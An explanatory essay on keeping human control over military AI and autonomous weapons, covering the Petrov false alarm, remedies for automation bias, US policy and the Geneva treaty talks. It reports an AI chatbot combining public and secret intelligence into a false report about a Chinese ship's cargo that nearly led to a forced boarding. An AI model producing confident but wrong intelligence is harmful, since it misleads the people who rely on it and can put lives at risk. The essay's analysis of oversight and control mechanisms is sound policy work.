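A false report can endanger peace even if people control every weapon. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes such a case from that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the American military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

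Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like any other report.

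Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, discovered the mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that it is also unclear how the officials found the error.

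The analyst should have caught the mistake but didn't, possibly because of automation bias. Everyone who relied on the report repeated the error, much as identical drones share a software fault. The later check worked because the officials, unlike the planners of the Minab strike, rechecked the evidence instead of relying on the report. They also had time to do so, because a boarding takes a while to prepare and nobody had fired. If someone had launched an autonomous weapon without a radio link based on the same report, a closer look an hour later might have come too late.

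Intelligence officers made such mistakes before they had chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies war games at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what that assessment is based on.

One of CNN's anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately comment. A similar case from 1993 suggests that war was possible but not likely. American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China protested angrily but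 did not fight. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port, because a frightened sailor on either side might have opened fire.

### What Petrov knew in 1983

Keating contrasts the analyst with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when a satellite warning system indicated an American nuclear attack on 26 September 1983. Soviet doctrine required Petrov to report the attack to headquarters, but he reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

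Petrov knew the computer system was new and that it showed only five missiles. He thought a real first strike would involve far more, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches either. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might also have doubted it, so it is uncertain whether he prevented a war. But it was a dangerous time for a false alarm, because some Soviet leaders feared a coming NATO exercise would be cover for a surprise attack.

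Petrov had reason to distrust the machine that raised the alarm, and he could compare the alarm with his own idea of what an attack would look like. The officers who received the report on the Chinese ship saw a finished document that gave them little reason for doubt. Arms Control Today's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may similarly create "false confidence" in the information behind nuclear decisions. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but a president who makes the final decision can still base it on a false report.

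Petrov's success reveals little about how often people catch false alarms. Even if officers in his position caught only 30% of them, he would have had a 30% chance of catching this one. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, but would have dismissed a real attack too. Petrov later told the BBC that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would probably have reported an attack. He was also lucky in the kind of error he faced, because the same reasoning would have given him much less cause to doubt a warning of 500 missiles.

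## Which remedies address which failures?

Each remedy supplies one or two of the things a person needs to veto an attack, and a few limit the damage when nobody can veto it. The planners of the Minab strike needed a new photograph, so ten extra minutes with the same database would not have helped them. An operator trying to recall a drone needs a working link, which a new photograph would not provide.

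| Remedy | What it restores or replaces | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on target type, area, duration and number | Replaces a veto when time or the link is missing | Lawful targets outside the limits escape |
| Minimum review time | Time | Some moving targets escape |
| Independent checks and fresh data | Information about the target | Analysts' time, and delay |
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Independent judgement | Slower reviews, probably more false vetoes |
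| Training | Independent judgement and knowledge of the weapon | Crew time, repeated as people move on |
| A supervisor who can halt every weapon | Authority, and a view of faults that no single operator can see | Defences may be off when an attack comes |
| Certification before use | Knowledge of the weapon's weaknesses | Slower purchases and updates |
| A second AI | Replaces a reviewer who is too slow or out of contact | More false vetoes |

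### Limits set before launch

Before launch, a commander can restrict what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These limits still apply if the communications link fails or an attack happens too fast for anyone to judge.

Restricting the type of target probably does the most good. A munition that attacks only air-defence radars has to recognise a signal that few civilians transmit, whereas one that attacks people has to distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise when a fighter is surrendering. The Tornado shootdown is some evidence for narrow target types, because the British inquiry judged that Patriot's criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

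Limiting how many weapons are launched at once reduces the number of wrong attacks a fault can cause before it is caught. Suppose an army launches 100 drones in ten groups of ten and films what each group hits before launching the next. If a software fault sends every drone to a wrong target, the army makes ten wrong attacks instead of 100. But if the groups launch half an hour apart, the last leaves four and a half hours after the first, and by then the enemy will have moved whatever it can.

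Limits work badly when the situation changes after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and American policy leaves it unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away by then, so the search could spread over more than 300 square kilometres. A fixed boundary would settle how far the drones may search, but most of the tanks would escape.

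### A minimum time for each review

ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not cover defences that must react faster. ARI bases the five seconds on research that includes a laboratory study of drivers. It interprets the research as showing that people grasp very little of a situation in under three seconds, and that their understanding improves until about seven.

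ARI's five-second minimum is very little time for most strikes. At five seconds each, one person could review 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The Israeli officer described spending about 20 seconds on each Lavender target, which is four times the minimum. A driver working out where the other cars are also has an easier task than a reviewer working out who is inside a house. ARI calls the figure deliberately conservative and accepts that time alone does not make a review meaningful.

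ARI also cites the Patriot accidents, and says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If so, a five-second rule would have changed nothing. The rule fits the F/A-18 accident better, because a forced pause with an on-screen warning would have given the tactical director a chance to cancel a shot he had not meant to order. But Patriot would probably be exempt from the rule as a defensive system.

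The effect of such a law would also depend on whether the weapon attacks when nobody answers. ARI wants a person's approval to become the normal requirement. A law that guaranteed only the five seconds would also let the weapon attack at the end of a countdown, and if a drone had lost its link, the countdown would run out without anyone seeing it.

For bridges, depots and other buildings, an army could set the minimum at ten minutes and lose little except the reviewers' time.

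### Fresh evidence about old targets

Planners could give each target record an expiry date. If nobody had compared the site with a recent picture by that date, the software would block the target from going to approval. A block should work better than a warning because, according to CNN, officials ignored the warnings they received before Minab. A senior officer could still override the block, but would have to do so under their own name.

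In the earlier example, 96 of 1,000 records were wrong after ten years without a check. If comparing two pictures takes ten minutes and reveals 90% of changes, checking all 1,000 records takes about 167 hours and finds 86 of the 96 errors, or about one every two hours. If the records are only a year old, finding each error takes more than 18 hours, which is still time worth spending if the building turns out to be a school.

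The person checking needs a source other than the record being checked. The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship went back to the underlying intelligence, whereas a second reader of the finished report would have learned nothing new. An army also has to employ enough people to make these checks. At ten minutes a target, the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team could check 48 targets in an eight-hour shift.

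A new picture can't show everything. A former office may look the same from above after it becomes a school, and a mobile launcher will often be gone before a satellite passes over it. An expired record could also protect an enemy headquarters for a day while analysts work through the backlog.

### Judging before the machine's answer appears

A display can hide the software's label until the operator has entered a judgement, so that the label can't anchor that judgement. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it immediately with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so soldiers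 may look for ways around similar designs.

People who commit to an answer may also defend it when they are wrong. In a study by Berger and colleagues, participants answered first and kept their own answer in about two-thirds of the cases where the AI correctly disagreed. Judging first could therefore raise f as well as d.

If a weapon's display shows only the boats that the software considers hostile, the operator knows the software's judgment before assessing them. Mixing in boats that the software considers harmless could hide that judgment, but adding one for every proposed target would double the work. At two minutes per boat, 1,000 proposals would take nine eight-hour shifts instead of five.

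An army could also plant mistakes among the machine's proposals. Airport scanners do this by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into images of real bags, which keeps the staff looking and measures how much they miss. If the machine makes 50 proposals a shift and errs once in 1,000, planting two mistakes a shift would give the operator 40 planted mistakes for every real one. It doesn't matter if the operator takes a real mistake for a planted one, because both call for a veto. But the software must prevent anyone from firing at a planted target.

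### Training on the machine's mistakes

Students in Skitka's study followed fewer wrong instructions when they were explicitly warned about automation bias, but putting the word "Verify" on each instruction had no effect. That suggests training works better than on-screen reminders. Practice with the machine's actual mistakes should work better still, though most of the evidence from trained crews, such as those of the Patriot batteries, is about what went wrong without such practice.

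A simulator can show crews more of the machine's mistakes than they would see in service. A crew that reviews 500 simulated proposals, 50 of them wrong, sees as many mistakes as it would in 1,000 shifts of 50 proposals each with a machine that errs once in 1,000 proposals. But a crew that has seen one proposal in ten fail may distrust the real weapon and veto too many of its proposals. Instructors can reduce this by stating the real error rate and ending the course with long runs in which the machine is right.

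Superiors also need practice responding to objections. A crew could rehearse a rule that any objection, like the lone one on the Vincennes, triggers a second check of the aircraft's altitude and identity. The check takes a few seconds, and the person objecting doesn't have to persuade anyone first.

None of these remedies keeps a person alert through an uneventful night watch. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for decades, doubted that any amount of training would be adequate for that job.

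### A supervisor who can stop every weapon

A single operator who vetoes one bad proposal has no reason to suspect the software, but a supervisor who sees every operator's vetoes might. If operators normally veto one proposal in a hundred, five vetoes in a batch of 50 would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 batches. A supervisor who saw that would have good reason to halt every weapon that runs the same software.

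This method works only if operators review attacks. When drones attack without review, supervisors have to rely on other signs, such as footage of what the drones hit. Supervisors also need to practice ordering a halt, because the battle watch captain on the Gettysburg took almost five minutes to do so after a radio warning. The order works only on weapons that can receive it or that stop by themselves when a permission signal ends.

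Halting everything is dangerous under attack. The Air Force's order after the F/A-18 accident left Patriot unable to do its job. It would be safer if the supervisor could stop automatic fire only in one direction, or only against one type of target, and let crews approve other shots by hand.

### Certification before use

ARI also wants weapons makers to prove their AI's reliability before they get a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its training data, its known failures, and the places and missions it isn't certified for. ARI gives the example of Maven, whose image recognition was trained on data from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use in Ukraine until it received satellite images from there.

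Proving that a weapon rarely errs takes many trials. If its true error rate is e and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a mistake is (1−e)ⁿ. That falls to 5% when n is about 3/e, so testers who want to be 95% confident of an error rate below one in 1,000 need about 3,000 flawless trials. Those trials support the claim only for conditions like those on the test range. Major software updates call for new trials, which is a serious burden in a war where both sides change their drones every few weeks. Simulation can supply most of the trials, but it won't include new decoys that the enemy introduces later.

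Certification gives the operator and the commander information about the weapon, but somebody has to act on it. Tests had revealed the Patriot faults before 2003, but the army used the system anyway. ARI's proposal has an advantage here because a weapon that failed would not get a contract.

### A second AI that checks the first

A second program can review an attack in a fraction of a second. It can also run on the drone, so it still works when the link is lost and no person can review anything.

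The value of a second AI that can veto attacks depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first AI proposes 1,000 attacks, ten of them wrong, and the second stops half of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. It prevents five wrong attacks and blocks about 20 correct ones, so it does more good than harm if a wrong attack is more than four times as bad as a false veto. If both AIs use the same camera and similar training data, a decoy that fools one may well fool the other. The second AI may then catch only one of the ten wrong attacks, and a wrong attack would have to be more than about 20 times as bad as a false veto to justify using it.

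Simple programs that check a separate source of information look more promising than a second classifier. Software that compared coordinates with a list of protected sites might have saved the hospital in Kunduz. The function that Palantir added to Maven after Minab does a similar job for data that a program can access. Nobody appears to have published a trial showing how many wrong attacks such checks prevent in combat.

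Operators may also check less themselves once they know a second program has checked. In Skitka's experiment, students working in pairs missed about as much as students working alone.

### Where should control sit?

ARI argues that a person should approve attacks as a rule, with exceptions for urgent defence. Its reasons are that machine-learning systems can fail without warning in conditions missing from their training data, that enemies will look for those failures, and that a person may notice what the software can't detect. ARI also points out that armies most want autonomy where communication links fail and decisions are fast, which is also where nobody can correct a mistake. This is a good argument for requiring human approval of strikes near civilians, where there is usually time for it. The argument doesn't address false vetoes, and it is weaker when a commander's only alternative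 to an autonomous drone is a heavier bombardment.

The American government relies mainly on design, testing and the decision to use a weapon to keep it under human control. Davidovic and Wood defend versions of this approach. In a 2018 paper the government argued that automated identification and targeting could let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, requiring approval for each attack may lead to more deaths. But the planners have to foresee what the weapon will encounter, and if the weapon leaves no recording, they may never learn that they were wrong.

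Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of armed conflict, has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Giving the operator a veto doesn't solve the problem of unpredictability, because the operator doesn't know when to use the veto. The case against targeting people is largely ethical, though machines' difficulty in recognising surrender supports it. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and scale. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

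Opponents reply that a ban on unpredictable weapons would add little because existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. But that law leaves each army to judge its own weapons, and a specific ban would give others a clearer standard to hold it to. A ban on targeting people has a more concrete drawback. It would forbid using a drone to search for soldiers on a front line empty of civilians, so crews would have to take more risks there. It would also be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a software update can turn a drone that attacks trucks into one that attacks people.

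Supporters of the three positions agree more than they appear to in debate. Most would accept an automatic gun that shoots down missiles at sea, and few would defend a drone that hunts for people in a city. They disagree most about a weapon that searches a limited area near the front without a communications link.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict applies to everyone who uses them, and most states have joined a 1977 protocol that requires them to check whether new weapons are lawful. The United States has not joined it but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A non-binding American declaration on responsible military AI had 58 endorsements by November 2024.

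Directive 3000.09 binds only the American military, and the Department of Defense can rewrite it. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a government paper that calls the term flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, places and kinds of war.

American policy requires human judgement about how, when, where, and why to use a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. A commander who studies a stretch of sea and then launches a munition that finds its own targets can meet this requirement. The policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although officials have not confirmed that the United States is developing any.

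The directive's procedures are more specific than its standard. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must test it again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Crews need training in what the weapon can and can't do. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development, and from three again before entering service. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

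Some weapons are exempt from the review or from the whole directive. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles from the review, if they attack equipment and not people. An analyst told the outlet that this made it easier to arm a robot dog. The directive also doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides by hand through a wire, which seem to include many fibre-optic drones.

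The directive covers information better than the other four conditions for a working veto. It sets no minimum review time, does not require every weapon to keep a link, and contains little about an operator who refuses a strike under pressure.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September, and no new version had appeared by late that month. By law, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any change within 30 days and explain why. It must also report any waiver of the senior review and, until the end of 2029, send a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

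The Pentagon has also pressed its suppliers to drop their own limits and accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A supplier's conditions can restrain an army only while the army keeps buying from that supplier.

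### Proposals in Congress

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what the phrase requires. According to the Arms Control Association, people would have to be able to supervise the weapons and to intervene in or end an attack. The weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how they selected targets. A new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

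The repository could be the most useful of these. Public inquiries examine the shots that killed the wrong people, but almost nobody counts the mistaken shots that crews refused to fire. Records of near misses would begin to show how often a human veto works, if crews report them honestly.

The draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban. Other Democrats introduced their own bills, and the committee took substantial parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

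The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The committee's draft assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these weapons work against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon asked that same year to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. With only a third of its budget, the office would struggle to supervise thousands of trials for each new system.

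The directive allows munitions with no receiver, but a duty to provide some way of ending an attack could rule them out. That would depend largely on whether a timer that destroys the munition after an hour would satisfy the duty. The draft is not yet law, and Congress was still weighing additions to the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun.

### What happened in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of experts has worked since 2024 on a draft written by its Dutch chair. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

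The draft's central phrase on the human role was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), also included bans on attacking civilians with autonomous weapons and on acquiring weapons that no army could use lawfully. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected that the drafters had deleted a requirement for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The requirement was back by August, when a working paper, ICRC (2026), supported both it and a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires.

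In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt that text or a stronger one. Instead, the expert group adopted a report that the United States and Russia had heavily watered down, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Support for rules remained broad, and on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

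At the conference, from 16 to 20 November, a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Russia refused the word "negotiate". According to Løvold, by 3:30 on Saturday morning "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

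The states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will decide at the end whether it will be legally binding. Jurist reports that the Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a single state could block it.

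### What the draft would change after a lost link

If states had adopted the August draft as binding law, it would have ruled out the most dangerous behaviour after a lost link, where a drone begins to hunt for vehicles over a city and its users can't anticipate and limit the effects. The draft's requirement for predictability would also have counted against a weapon that surprises its crew by starting a search when the signal drops.

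The draft would be much less clear about ten drones sent to search a small, empty stretch of front without a link, as in the test near Bakhmut. Their commander could argue that a careful judgement before launch was appropriate in that context. A government that wants a person to approve each attack could read the draft as requiring a link, so that government and the commander's could both sign it without changing what they do.

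The definition of the weapons can leave another gap. Reaching Critical Will reported that the chair had added "identify" to the description of weapons that "select and engage" targets, with a new paragraph to answer concerns that the addition would narrow the definition. Without that paragraph, the makers of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia might claim that people had identified the target by training its software on propane tanks. The more basic problem in that strike was the decision to attack a gas station in a city, which no requirement for human control would have prevented.

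Target-recommendation systems fall outside the draft because a person decides on the attack. The draft would therefore not have required a new photograph of the school in Minab or a longer review of the people Lavender proposed as targets. It would probably also not cover a drone that locks on to a truck its operator has chosen, even if the operator loses the link to the drone before a bus pulls up beside the truck.

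Negotiators could settle the main question with a rule that a weapon must end its attack after losing its link, unless a person has already chosen the particular target. That would permit the locked-on drones that both armies use in Ukraine and forbid the search near Bakhmut. It would also forbid munitions like the Harpy NG from searching for radars while out of contact, so the states that own them would probably resist it, and any one of the 128 members can block it.
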